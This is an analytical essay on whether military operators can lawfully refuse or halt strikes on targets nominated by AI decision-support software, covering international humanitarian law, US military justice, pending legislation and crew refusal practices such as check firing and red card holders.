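The practical half of this test is fairly easy to apply. A pilot still holding the release button passes it, and a drone operator who has lost the radio link does not. Authority is harder to judge because the military decides who has it. If a battery's standing procedures let the operator withhold fire, the operator has the authority to stop and therefore a duty to stop when the facts require it. If the procedures reserve that decision for the battalion, the operator may have neither. A government could therefore narrow the duty by giving its operators less authority. Britain presumably meant only to protect soldiers from blame for attacks they could not stop, but under its statement, a right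 to refuse would have to formally give operators the authority to stop an attack.

The clause also applies only once it becomes *apparent* that the target is not military, and an operator's nagging doubt does not meet that threshold. The doubt still has legal weight, because the duty to verify continues until the attack and the presumption of civilian status applies in the meantime. The natural response is to hold the attack and check the target. If the check confirms the doubt, the duty to cancel applies.

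The United States signed the Protocol in 1977 but never ratified it, so neither Article 57 nor Britain's reading of it binds American operators as treaty law. They work under customary law, which binds all states, and under the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*. Sari treats the duty to verify as customary. The manual requires attackers to confirm that the person or object is the intended target, and it lists reviewing the accuracy and reliability of the information as the first feasible precaution. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law also includes the duty to cancel, but the United States has objected to the study's methods, so the study does not settle the American position.

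Whether Article 57 applies hardly matters for an American operator who *knows* that the target is a civilian. The United States accepts that its forces may not direct attacks at civilians, so an operator who continues is knowingly taking part in an unlawful attack. The uncertainty affects operators who only suspect that the target is a civilian.

### Can a machine's label count as positive identification?

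NATO defines positive identification as recognition, based on observing and analysing a target's characteristics, that gives reasonable certainty that a specific entity is a valid military objective. The definition does not require a human to do the recognising. Sari's analysis is the most useful for testing whether software can do it, because he divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and individuation, which means confirming that what is about to be hit is what the attacker verified.

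He examines two Israeli weapons. The first, the Harpy, is a drone that circles an area, listens for radar signals and compares them with a library of hostile air-defence radars. When it finds a match, it dives onto the source. Before launch, people decide that such radars are military objectives and set how close a match must be. The machine gathers the signals, assesses the match and picks out the individual radar. It does little of the legal assessment, because the radar emission it detects is the feature that defines the target category.

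The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb whose camera software learns what a type of target looks like. Sari imagines a more independent version that searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, ranks what it finds and chooses among them. It would identify targets by what he calls proxy features, such as a vehicle's shape, which stand in for the facts that matter in law. The identification is only as reliable as the link between those features and those facts. A gun barrel is strong evidence that a vehicle is military, but the appearance of a white pickup truck does not reliably show whether it is military or civilian.

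Sari concludes that the duty to verify does not reserve any of the four tasks for humans. In Sari's view, a machine could in some circumstances perform them all, if it can verify targets well enough and the military benefit of relying on it outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. The ICRC disagrees. It accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks, but holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful. For an autonomous weapon, it holds that they must do so when they activate it.

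Sari replies that the operator of a target-seeking weapon cannot verify the individual target at activation, because the weapon has not found one yet. Taken strictly, the ICRC's position would make every such weapon unlawful, a result that some scholars accept but the ICRC does not. This is a strong argument against a flat ban on delegating legal judgements. It gives less support to the claim that any present system makes those judgements well, which Sari treats as depending on the technology and the circumstances.

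The dispute matters less when an operator is asked to approve a nomination, because a human is already present and looking. Sari argues that if people can feasibly verify a target with higher confidence than the machine can, the duty to do everything feasible requires their involvement, other things being equal. It seems to follow that a commander cannot rely on the label alone and ignore what the operator can see. The main counterargument is that checking takes time, and Sari accepts that it may sometimes delay an attack until almost none of its military advantage remains. A crew facing a missile 83 seconds away could reasonably rely on the machine, but a headquarters could not do so when striking a building that has stood in the same place for years.

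A label can also meet the procedural requirements for identifying a target without establishing that an attack would be lawful. Sari cites Merel Ekelhof, who has studied how militaries select targets, as saying that a single intelligence source may sometimes be enough for a formal positive identification without showing that the object is a lawful target. Denmark asks for several types of intelligence, preferably independent of one another. Maven and an analyst who both relied on the same database would not meet that preference.

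### A vehicle at 0.94, with children beside it

Suppose a decision-support system reports 0.94 confidence that a parked vehicle is hostile, but the operator sees children standing next to the vehicle in the drone video. Their presence is relevant both to whether the vehicle is a lawful target and to the separate question of whether striking it would do excessive harm.

Developers have to compare a system's confidence scores with what the objects turned out to be before a score of 0.94 can be taken to mean that 94 of every 100 vehicles with that score are hostile. A system tuned in clear weather may still produce a 0.94 in a dust storm, where the score may be less reliable. Even if the figure is accurate, at a thousand such strikes a day, 60 would hit the wrong vehicle.

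If the software did not take the children into account, the operator has new evidence. How much it should change the estimate depends on how often children stand near each kind of vehicle. Let *k* be the number of times likelier they are to appear beside a civilian vehicle than beside a hostile one. Then:

*odds that it is hostile, after seeing the children = odds before ÷ k*

The odds before are 94 to 6, or about 15.7 to 1. The values of *k* below are invented for illustration.

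| *k* | Chance that the vehicle is hostile |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 61% |
| 20 | 44% |

With a *k* of 10, the probability is 61%, which still meets Norway's standard of more likely than not, but few people would call it reasonable certainty. With a *k* of 20, the vehicle meets neither standard. An operator won't do this calculation at a console and will rarely know *k*, but it shows that a reasonable person can accept the machine's 0.94 and still think the strike lacks positive identification. The operator should say what the video shows, ask whether the software used it, and request a hold while someone looks for a second source. There is usually time for this when the vehicle is parked.

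In some wars, fighters routinely park in busy streets, and children are almost as common around their vehicles as around anyone else's. Then *k* is close to 1, and seeing children near a vehicle hardly weakens the label. The operator has little ground for disputing it, even though the children are in just as much danger.

The danger to bystanders falls under the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The machine's score has no bearing on this, even at 1.00. A launcher about to fire rockets at a town might justify a risk to them that an empty supply lorry would not. Sari reports near-universal agreement that proportionality is among the hardest rules to apply and that present AI cannot make the judgements it requires. He adds that nobody can assess it properly without knowing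 the actual target and its immediate surroundings, the kind of information the operator has just acquired.

Proportionality applies only to attacks on military objectives, so the commander must first establish what the vehicle is. Arguing that it would be a valuable target if it were hostile can't justify the strike. Doubt creates a presumption of civilian status but no presumption that harm is excessive, so an operator who is unsure about proportionality has a weaker legal basis for refusing than one who is unsure about identity.

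What happens then depends largely on what the officer with target engagement authority already knew. If the estimate of civilian harm assumed an empty street, the children's presence is new information, and the officer has to reconsider. The officer might delay the strike until they leave or use a smaller weapon. If the estimate already included them and the officer judged the harm acceptable, the operator is disagreeing with a superior's judgement rather than supplying new information. The law still forbids an excessive attack, but the operator will find it much harder to show that this attack is excessive.

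### What current policy would give this operator

The central text in American policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment." The directive covers weapon systems, so software that only recommends a target may fall outside it. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 tasking the Pentagon with rewriting the directive. Just Security gives the deadline as 90 days, which ran out in early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision by December, so the 2023 text is still the one to use.

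Some members of Congress want firmer rules. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence authorisation bill on 10 June. According to Liang, it would write the human-judgment standard into law and require designs that let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force." *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) attributes a provision on human authority over lethal force to Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona. Most of the committee's text follows a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

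The draft sets practical requirements for human judgment. Systems would have to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or terminate, provide a fail-safe for manual control and give controllers adequate monitoring data. They would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Centcom seems to have lacked such records for the al-Qaim strike. A central repository would log failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. An operator's refusal that averted a bad strike would presumably count as a near miss, and over time such entries could show how often refusals were right. The Pentagon's testing office would check the systems, although this year's budget request would cut its funds by two-thirds.

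All this would strengthen the operator's power to stop an attack, but it would not protect an operator who does so. Liang's account of the draft mentions no protection from punishment for someone who ends an engagement in good faith and turns out to be wrong. "Ultimate human responsibility" could even make matters worse, if it leaves operators answerable for the result without making it safe for them to refuse.

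The draft is not law either. The House committee's version is less detailed and defers more to the Pentagon, mainly telling the department to update its directive. The full House passed its bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate had failed eight days earlier. The last firm reports date from October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include safeguards and the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* treated the final text as undecided. In December 2026, the Senate's clauses are best read as a committee proposal that may not survive.

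International talks have made slightly more progress but are also unfinished. They fall under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). The conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November, gave the experts two more years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal status, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

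Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so one objector can block a decision. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations would not accept even the word "negotiate," and the conference settled on "develop." The UN's disarmament chief called the result a significant achievement, but the ICRC regretted it and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations at the General Assembly a month before.

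Even a binding treaty might not cover the operator with the 0.94 vehicle. The experts' draft of June 2026, which Sari examines, excludes systems from its definition of an autonomous weapon if their users determine the specific target themselves. A system whose nominations a person approves therefore tends to fall outside the definition. Some delegations objected that this could be true even if the person merely rubber-stamps the machine's proposals. If they are right, a nominal 20-second review would be enough to avoid the new rules.

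The draft comes closest to a right to refuse in its chain-of-command clause, which requires states to ensure "assessment of legal obligations by a human." Sari finds this ambiguous because it may mean that a person must make the legal assessment, or only that a person must be responsible for it. On either reading, the duty falls on the state, which could fulfil it by having a commander make the assessment and overrule the operator.

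Article 57(2)(b) is the most helpful of these texts to the operator because it makes stopping a legal duty once the facts are apparent. None of the texts protects an operator who stops because of a reasonable doubt that later proves mistaken. If the officer with authority has heard about the children and considered the video but orders the strike anyway, the operator's position depends on the law of military orders.

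## When can a service member lawfully refuse an order to strike?

Armed forces punish members who disobey lawful orders, and most also hold them responsible for obeying an order to commit an obvious crime. An operator who doubts a target must work out which of these rules applies. Courts developed much of this law in trials of soldiers who had obeyed, so the law is clearer on when orders excuse a killing than on when someone may refuse to take part in one.

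### When orders are no excuse

Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, sets the international standard. A person who commits a war crime under orders escapes responsibility only if they had a legal obligation to obey, they did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not "manifestly unlawful." Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty, but their own courts apply a similar test.

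Israel's version comes from the Kafr Qasim massacre. On 29 October 1956, the first day of the Suez war, the army brought forward a curfew on Arab villages near the Jordanian border while many villagers were still at work. Border police at Kafr Qasim had orders to shoot anyone who broke the curfew, and they killed nearly 50 people who were returning home. Officers in neighbouring villages had similar orders but mostly let latecomers through.

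A military court convicted eight of the men in 1958. Judge Benjamin Halevy wrote that a manifestly unlawful order has a warning flying over it like a black flag. Under his test, the wrong has to be plain to anyone who is not blind or heartless, so illegality that only a lawyer could detect does not qualify.

This test works well when the crime is clear from the order itself, as it was at Kafr Qasim. But an order to engage a numbered track on a Patriot console uses the same words whether the aircraft is a bomber or an airliner. If the order is wrong, it is because of a fact about the target that the operator may be the only person to have noticed.

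### The American rules for someone who refuses

The Uniform Code of Military Justice, a federal statute, governs American service members. The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), a collection for lawyers, reprints the main provisions. Article 90 punishes anyone who wilfully disobeys a lawful command from a superior commissioned officer, and in time of war the maximum penalty is death. Article 92 covers failure to obey other lawful orders and regulations. According to an analysis in Lawfare, Article 90 applies only if the officer directed the command specifically at the subordinate. An operator who refuses an officer's personal order to fire therefore faces a more serious risk than one who disobeys a general instruction.

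An operator can also be prosecuted for not striking when there was no direct order. Article 99 makes it an offence to wilfully fail to do one's utmost to destroy an enemy one has a duty to destroy, and the maximum penalty is again death. An honest doubt about whether the target is an enemy should be a good answer to that charge, but the operator might have to give it at a trial.

Both disobedience offences apply only to lawful orders. However, under the Manual for Courts-Martial, the president's rules for military trials, a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and such an order is "disobeyed at the peril of the subordinate." The inference does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. In *United States v. Hayes* (2025), the Navy-Marine Corps Court of Criminal Appeals repeated the rule and added that a lawful order must have a valid military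 purpose, a requirement that a strike on a suspected enemy easily meets.

The military judge decides whether an order was lawful, and the accused's sincere belief that it was unlawful does not affect the ruling. In 1995 Michael New, an Army medic, refused to wear United Nations insignia for a peacekeeping mission in Macedonia because he believed the deployment was illegal. The judge ruled the order lawful, and a panel convicted New under Article 92 and sentenced him to a bad-conduct discharge (*United States v. New*).

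The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* requires service members to refuse an order to violate the law of war if the order is clearly illegal or they know it is illegal. But they do not have to screen their superiors' orders for doubtful points of law, and they may presume that an order is lawful unless they have specific knowledge otherwise. Their duty to refuse is also limited when they are not competent to judge whether a rule has been broken.

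In *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law*, Maurer (2026) points out that American military law has no exact definition of an unlawful order and no offence of failing to disobey one, although disobeying such orders is a strong professional norm. A soldier who carries out an unlawful order can be prosecuted for the resulting crime, such as murder, and may then plead obedience to orders. That defence fails if the soldier knew that the order was unlawful or if a person of ordinary sense would have known.

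The table puts these rules together for someone in a court-martial.

| The order was | If the operator obeyed | If the operator refused |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | No offence | Guilty of disobedience |
| Unlawful, but not obviously | Excused, unless the operator knew | Not guilty, if the judge agrees that it was unlawful |
| Obviously unlawful | No defence | Not guilty |

An operator who cannot tell whether an order is lawful, and sees nothing obviously wrong with it, runs little legal risk by obeying and a serious one by refusing. An army could hardly function if every subordinate could delay an order until someone proved it was legal, but this imbalance of risk pushes an uncertain operator towards firing.

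### An order to fire on people who have surrendered

A drone operator who is ordered to fire on people who have visibly surrendered must refuse. The law of war protects anyone who clearly shows an intention to surrender and stops fighting, so the order is manifestly unlawful. Neither disobedience offence applies to the refusal, and if a commander brings charges anyway, the military judge should rule that the order was unlawful. An operator who fires cannot use the order as a defence.

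Even this case can become less clear in practice. According to a military log that WikiLeaks published in 2010, an American Apache helicopter crew in Iraq reported in February 2007 that two men wanted to surrender. A military lawyer advised the crew that the men could not surrender to an aircraft and were still valid targets, and the crew killed them. After receiving that advice, the crew could have argued that the illegality was no longer obvious to them.

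On 2 September 2025, after an American strike on a suspected drug-smuggling boat, a second strike reportedly killed survivors clinging to the wreckage. The *Law of War Manual* uses orders to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of clearly illegal orders. Maurer cites press reports that Hegseth had given an order to kill everyone on board, and argues that such an order would have been illegal and that the admiral in charge should have disobeyed it. Hegseth denied giving it.

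### An order to fire on what looks like a school bus

Suppose the software labels a vehicle as a missile carrier. The officer who gives the order to strike believes the label, but the operator believes the vehicle is a school bus. Commanders are judged in law on the information reasonably available to them at the time, a principle dating to the trial of the German general Lothar Rendulic after the Second World War. If the officer's belief is reasonable, the order is lawful even if the vehicle turns out to be a bus full of children.

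The operator is in a different position because they have different information. If they fire believing the vehicle is a school bus, they are choosing to attack civilians, and the order will probably not excuse them. But if they refuse and the vehicle turns out to be a missile carrier, they have disobeyed a lawful order.

An operator's best protection is to report what they see before refusing. After hearing the report, the officer will find it harder to hold a reasonable belief that the target label is correct, and may have a duty to cancel the attack. An officer who then repeats the order without checking takes on much of the legal risk. If the operator withholds fire without reporting, the officer learns nothing new and the order is as lawful as it was.

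The operator may also have a defence of mistake of fact. The court-martial rules excuse someone who acted on a mistaken belief about the facts if the act would have been innocent had the belief been true. Courts often require the mistake to be reasonable as well as honest. The defence seems to fit here, because refusing to attack the vehicle would have been right if it really had been a school bus. How a court would apply it to a refusal to fire is uncertain, however, because the judge decides whether the order was lawful and could treat the operator's mistake as one about the law.

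If the operator refuses, the officer can immediately hand the controls to someone else. A commander then decides whether to bring charges. At trial, the judge rules on whether the order was lawful, and the panel, the military equivalent of a jury, decides what the operator believed. The best evidence would be the recorded video and the operator's report. Investigators may find out what the vehicle was if another crew hits it, but if it drives away, the operator may never be able to prove that it was a bus.

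### An order to fire on someone the operator cannot identify

The hardest case for the operator, and probably the most common, is one in which the video neither confirms nor contradicts the software's label. For example, the software has labelled a man as a suspected fighter, and the operator sees him walking along a road.

The order is lawful if the commander has reasonable grounds to rely on the label. It is not manifestly unlawful, so the presumption of lawfulness applies in full. The defence of mistake is little use either, because the operator does not know who the man is and so has not mistaken him for anyone. Perversely, someone who is confident but wrong may have a better defence than someone who admits to being unsure, which gives operators a reason to overstate their certainty.

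A service member's strongest argument for refusing to strike is that they lack the positive identification the rules of engagement require. An officer who insists on firing without it may be exceeding the authority higher command has granted, and a court could find the order unlawful for that reason. If higher command accepts the machine's label as positive identification, the law on obeying orders gives the service member almost no protection.

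A refusal to strike may never reach a judge. The commander can drop the matter, reprimand the operator or impose nonjudicial punishment under Article 15, deciding both guilt and penalty. A service member can normally refuse nonjudicial punishment and demand a court-martial, but one attached to or embarked on a ship cannot. An Aegis operator who withholds fire on a doubtful track could therefore have to accept the captain's judgement and could appeal only to a higher commander. The operator could also face informal reprisals, which require no legal procedure.

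Maurer wants Congress to define an unlawful order, punish those who knowingly or recklessly give one, and make obeying one a dereliction of duty. He would keep the presumption of lawfulness but encourage or require uncertain subordinates to ask for clarification. The clarification proposal would help the operator most, because it would make asking about the target a normal part of handling an order. The new definition would help less, because it addresses uncertainty about the law, whereas this operator is uncertain about a fact. Punishing people who obey unlawful orders could make operators fear prosecution for firing as well as for refusing, without making it safer to raise a doubt.

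### Refusing on grounds of conscience

A person can also refuse because they believe an act is morally wrong, whether or not it is legal. Germany gave such refusals unusually strong protection in the case of Major Florian Pfaff, who worked on a military software project. After the invasion of Iraq began in 2003, Pfaff asked whether his work might support the war, which he considered illegal. His superior could not rule it out, so Pfaff refused to continue. A military disciplinary court demoted him to captain.

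The Federal Administrative Court overturned Pfaff's demotion in June 2005. It held that soldiers keep the freedom of conscience that the German constitution guarantees, and can rely on it without applying for recognition as conscientious objectors. Pfaff had to show that he had made a serious moral decision that he felt bound to follow. When a soldier has made such a decision, the armed forces should offer them work that does not violate their conscience. Pfaff did not have to prove that the war was illegal, though the court expressed grave doubts about the legality of the war and of Germany's support for it.

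In 2005 Flight Lieutenant Malcolm Kendall-Smith, a Royal Air Force doctor, refused to train for and deploy to Iraq. He argued that the war was illegal and that he therefore had a duty to disobey. The judge advocate, who rules on the law at a court-martial, found that by 2005 British forces were in Iraq with the authority of the UN Security Council, so the orders were lawful whether or not the 2003 invasion had been. In April 2006 the court-martial convicted Kendall-Smith on five charges, sentenced him to eight months in prison and dismissed him from the service.

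Both men objected to the same war, but their cases raised different questions. Kendall-Smith relied on a claim about international law and lost when the judge rejected it. Pfaff could succeed even if he was wrong about the law, because the court examined the seriousness of his moral decision. The two countries' rules also differ. Britain lets serving members apply for discharge as conscientious objectors, but applying does not entitle them to disobey orders in the meantime.

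The United States recognises conscientious objectors only if they sincerely oppose taking part in war in any form. In *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld the refusal to exempt people who objected only to particular wars. An operator who accepts the war and most strikes, but cannot in conscience kill one unidentified man, has no claim under this system. An application also takes months, far longer than an operator has to decide whether to carry out a strike.

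The German approach might protect this operator if they sincerely believed it was wrong to kill without better evidence. Factual doubt without that moral conviction would not be enough. The remedy is to move the person to other work, so somebody else could carry out the strike.

### The dispute over telling troops they can refuse

American politicians began arguing about these rules in public on 18 November 2025, when six Democratic members of Congress, all with military or intelligence backgrounds, released a video for service members. One of them, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, said, "Our laws are clear. You can refuse illegal orders." The lawmakers did not specify which orders they meant, but the video appeared during legal disputes over the boat strikes and the deployment of National Guard troops to American cities, as Cole (2026) reports in *Appeals court appears poised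 to reject Hegseth’s bid to punish Mark Kelly*.

President Trump accused the six lawmakers of sedition. Hegseth opened an investigation of Kelly, saying that Kelly was the only one of the six who had formally retired from the military and so remained under the Pentagon's jurisdiction, according to Fox News' *Federal judge blocks Pentagon from demoting Mark Kelly over controversial military video*. On 5 January 2026, Hegseth censured Kelly and started proceedings that could reduce his retired rank and pay. Kelly sued a week later. Federal prosecutors also tried to indict all six, but a grand jury refused on 10 February.

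Two days after that, Judge Richard Leon temporarily barred the Pentagon from enforcing the censure or proceeding with the demotion. In *Kelly v. Hegseth* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026), he found that Kelly was likely to win his claim that the punishment violated his freedom of speech. The administration appealed on 24 February. According to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*, two of the three appeal judges seemed likely to side with Kelly at a hearing on 7 May, while Judge Karen Henderson seemed more sympathetic to the government. In mid-September the injunction was still in force and the appeal was pending, according to RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026). No court had made a final ruling on the case.

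The government argued that Kelly had done more than restate the law. In Hegseth's view, Kelly had called lawful operations illegal and encouraged troops to refuse related orders, which could confuse them about their duty and weaken the chain of command. The government relied on *Parker v. Levy* (1974), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of an Army captain who had urged soldiers to refuse to fight in Vietnam. The Court reasoned that the military's need for obedience allows it to restrict speech that civilians are free to use. The practical concern is that a soldier who took the video as a reason to refuse a disputed but lawful order could go to prison, and the lawmakers could not prevent it.

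Kelly's supporters replied that the video stated a rule the military itself teaches. Judge Nina Pillard said at the appeal hearing that every cadet at the Naval Academy learns it. Forty-one former military leaders, including former Army and Navy secretaries, told the district court that Kelly had restated settled law and that punishing him would discourage other veterans from speaking, according to *Kelly v. Hegseth*, a summary by States United, which represented the leaders. Kelly's lawyers also cited a 2016 speech by Hegseth, as Rizzo notes in *Judge halts Hegseth’s bid to punish Sen. Kelly for video message*.

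The video's supporters have the better argument about its wording, since refusing an illegal order does not breach any duty to obey. Maurer also cites a late-1970s survey of more than 700 paratroopers. Those most committed to the military were the most likely to support obeying legal orders, but they did not support obeying definitely illegal ones. These were opinions, not decisions in combat, but they count against the idea that good discipline requires obeying every order. The government's concern is stronger for orders whose legality is uncertain. Kelly says the laws are clear, which is true for firing on shipwrecked sailors but not for firing on the unidentified man on the road.

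A final victory for Kelly on these grounds would do little to help a serving operator. Judge Leon relied on Kelly's position as a retiree and a member of Congress, and accepted that active-duty troops have less freedom to say things that undermine the chain of command. He cited a case in which a court upheld the punishment of a reserve officer who had urged squadron members to disregard orders. An operator who tells the officer in charge that a target looks wrong is reporting information, which is part of the job. Persuading the rest of the crew not to fire is much riskier. Under Article 94, people who refuse orders together commit mutiny if they intend to override lawful military authority, and the maximum penalty is death. Two Patriot operators who agree that a track is an airliner would therefore be wise to report it separately and each decide alone whether to refuse.

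## Which crews can already stop an attack?

Refusing a direct order is legally risky, but armed forces also have practices that make stopping fire a normal part of somebody's job. That person may be the most junior member of the crew or may answer to a different government from the one that proposed the strike.

### Check firing and abort calls

A howitzer battery usually fires at a target its crews cannot see. An observer reports the position, a fire direction centre turns it into aiming data, and the gun crews load and fire. A mistake at any of these points can send a shell into friendly troops, and the first person to notice may be a loader. The US Army's 1996 manual for cannon batteries therefore lets anyone call "check firing" in an emergency or on seeing a safety violation. The call can be spoken or given by hand signal, and all the guns stop at once without the caller having to justify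 it first. Leaders then look for the cause, and the guns do not fire again until someone in control of them orders "cancel check firing."

The call only pauses firing, so a mistaken call delays the battery and may let a fleeting target escape. It works best against mistakes that people can see from where they stand. A loader may notice the wrong charge or a barrel pointing in an odd direction, but has no way of knowing that the coordinates belong to a school. The battery depends on its observer to catch that kind of mistake.

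Pilots and controllers use a similar call when aircraft attack close to friendly troops. A controller on the ground or in another aircraft describes the target and clears the pilot to attack. Under US joint doctrine, the controller can still call off the attack after giving clearance, and must do so if the aircraft is lined up on the wrong target or friendly troops seem to be in danger. The usual words are "abort, abort, abort." The pilot then ends the run without releasing a weapon or waiting for an explanation, and needs a new clearance to try again. Crews and controllers can agree on a code to authenticate the call, because otherwise an enemy listening to the frequency could call off attacks.

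The pilot can also stop the attack, by calling an abort or not releasing the weapon. Two people with different views of the target can therefore each prevent the strike, and neither can overrule the other's refusal on the spot. The controller may know where friendly troops are, while the pilot may see a vehicle or a person that the controller cannot.

### Reaper crews

British crews flew the Reaper, an armed drone, over Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria from ground stations thousands of kilometres away. A pilot commanded the aircraft and fired its weapons. A sensor operator controlled the camera and the laser that guided the missiles, and a mission intelligence coordinator handled information from outside. The academic Peter Lee interviewed members of the Royal Air Force's Reaper squadrons for *Reaper Force* (2018). His account suggests that crews treated a doubt from any of the three crew members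 as a reason to hold off, and saw declining a shot as part of their professional judgement.

The practice is less formal than an artillery drill. A crew member can voice a doubt over the intercom in ordinary words, and would normally give a reason so the others know what to look for. The pilot holds fire while the crew checks, then decides as captain whether to continue.

The sensor operator also has a physical means of refusing. A laser-guided missile fired from several kilometres away may take 20 seconds or more to arrive, and the operator has to keep the laser on the target throughout. If a child walks into view, the operator can steer the missile away by moving the laser to empty ground. Few other junior crew members can abort an attack after launch.

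Lee's evidence comes mainly from people the air force allowed him to meet, so it is better evidence of how the squadrons understood the norm than of how often people followed it. The three crew members also watch largely the same video, so a misleading picture may mislead all three.

### The two-person rule

The United States requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or its critical controls. Each must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman missile control centre, two officers have to turn their launch keys together, at consoles too far apart for one person to reach both. A second crew in another centre normally has to do the same.

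Both officers must consent to a launch, so either can refuse without saying anything by not turning the key. But one crew's refusal will probably not prevent the launch. A squadron has five control centres, any of which can take over all 50 of its missiles, so other crews can launch the refusing officer's missiles.

The rule is meant to prevent unauthorised launches, and it gives officers no right to question an authorised one. The president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training as a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him. Launch officers therefore have the power to refuse an order and a duty to refuse an invalid one, but they have very little protection if they refuse a valid one.

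### What airlines learned about junior pilots

Check firing and the two-person rule are older than modern crew training, but military aircrews' habit of speaking up owes much to the airlines. In 1977 a KLM captain began his take-off at Tenerife while a Pan Am aircraft was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was clear, the captain said yes, and the collision killed 583 people. The next year a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, working on a landing-gear problem until the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The flight engineer had mentioned the fuel, but not forcefully enough to change the captain's mind.

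The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, recommended training captains to listen and junior crew to be assertive. NASA held a workshop on the problem in 1979, and United Airlines began a training programme in 1981. The method became known as crew resource management. Crews practise dividing up the work, saying what they see and questioning one another's decisions. Captains learn to invite objections, and junior pilots learn to state a concern and propose a remedy instead of hinting.

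The two-challenge rule gives a junior pilot a procedure to follow if this fails. In the US Army's version, if a crew member does not respond adequately to two consecutive challenges, another crew member can take over their duties. The rule was originally meant to protect against a pilot becoming incapacitated without anyone noticing. It also means the junior pilot doesn't have to decide whether the captain is ill, distracted or stubborn before taking over.

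*A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers*, published by the NTSB in 1994, identified 302 crew errors in 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990. Seventy of these errors were failures to monitor or challenge another crew member's mistake, and they occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. Most of these failures involved a first officer who did not challenge a captain.

The captain was flying the aircraft in more than 80% of the accidents, although captains and first officers usually take turns. A plausible explanation is that a captain who sees a first officer make a mistake can take the controls, while a first officer has to challenge a superior. Familiarity also seems to matter. Among the accidents for which the board had the information, 73% happened on the first day the two pilots flew together, and 44% on their first flight together.

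These figures show how often crew members stayed silent before an accident, but not how often a challenge would have prevented one. The board studied only accidents, so its sample leaves out flights that landed safely after somebody spoke up, as well as needless challenges. Investigators also judged the crews' decisions knowing which had ended badly. The comparison with weapons is limited too, because a pilot who abandons a doubtful landing can usually fly round and try again, whereas a crew that holds fire on a real attacker may not get a second chance.

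The US Navy has its own norm for speaking up, called forceful backup, which it developed in its nuclear submarines. Any watchstander, whatever their rank, who sees an error must say so and press the point until someone resolves it. They can use ordinary words but must state the problem clearly. Navy leaders promoted the same habit in surface ships after two destroyers collided with merchant vessels in 2017, killing 17 sailors. Nothing stops until the officer in charge acts on the warning, so forceful backup gives sailors a duty to speak but not necessarily the power to stop an attack. It failed aboard the cruiser USS Gettysburg in 2024.

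### How a country holds a red card

Coalitions formalize refusal further through the red card holder, a national officer in the coalition headquarters who can bar that nation's forces from striking a given target. Governments want one because, as Goddard (2017) explains in *Understanding the Challenge of Legal Interoperability in Coalition Operations*, a state that lends its jets to a coalition almost always keeps some control over them, including the power to discipline its personnel, and so remains legally responsible for what they attack.

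Close allies can disagree about whether a target is lawful. They may have joined different treaties or read the same rule differently. The United States, for instance, counts some economic targets as military because they sustain an enemy's war effort, but many of its NATO allies do not. Even when states agree on the rule, their officers may judge the facts differently, and some governments are more willing than others to risk a court ruling against them.

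A central headquarters, usually under American leadership, first prepares a target and chooses an aircraft to attack it. According to Goddard, the coalition commander and the red card holder of each state whose forces might take part then consider the strike, usually in parallel. The holder needs legal advice on their own country's position and all the imagery and other intelligence needed for an informed decision.

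Before a country's jet strikes a target in a coalition air war, that country's red card team must approve. *Optimizing Coalition Air Warfare* (Jacobsen and Saugmann, 2019) draws on interviews with members of Danish red card teams. Jacobsen and Saugmann found that the team had become part of what a state sends with its aircraft, along with mechanics and other support staff. They argue more broadly that people in such jobs on the ground determine how each country's reading of international law affects the conduct of an air war.

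The holder works with legal and intelligence experts. According to Utrecht University's summary of the study, the team asks whether it is allowed to strike the target, whether it wants to, and whether it can with the weapons available. The second question gives the team much more freedom than an operator has after receiving an order to fire. The team can refuse a lawful strike because its government considers the risk too high, without having to prove that anyone else made a mistake.

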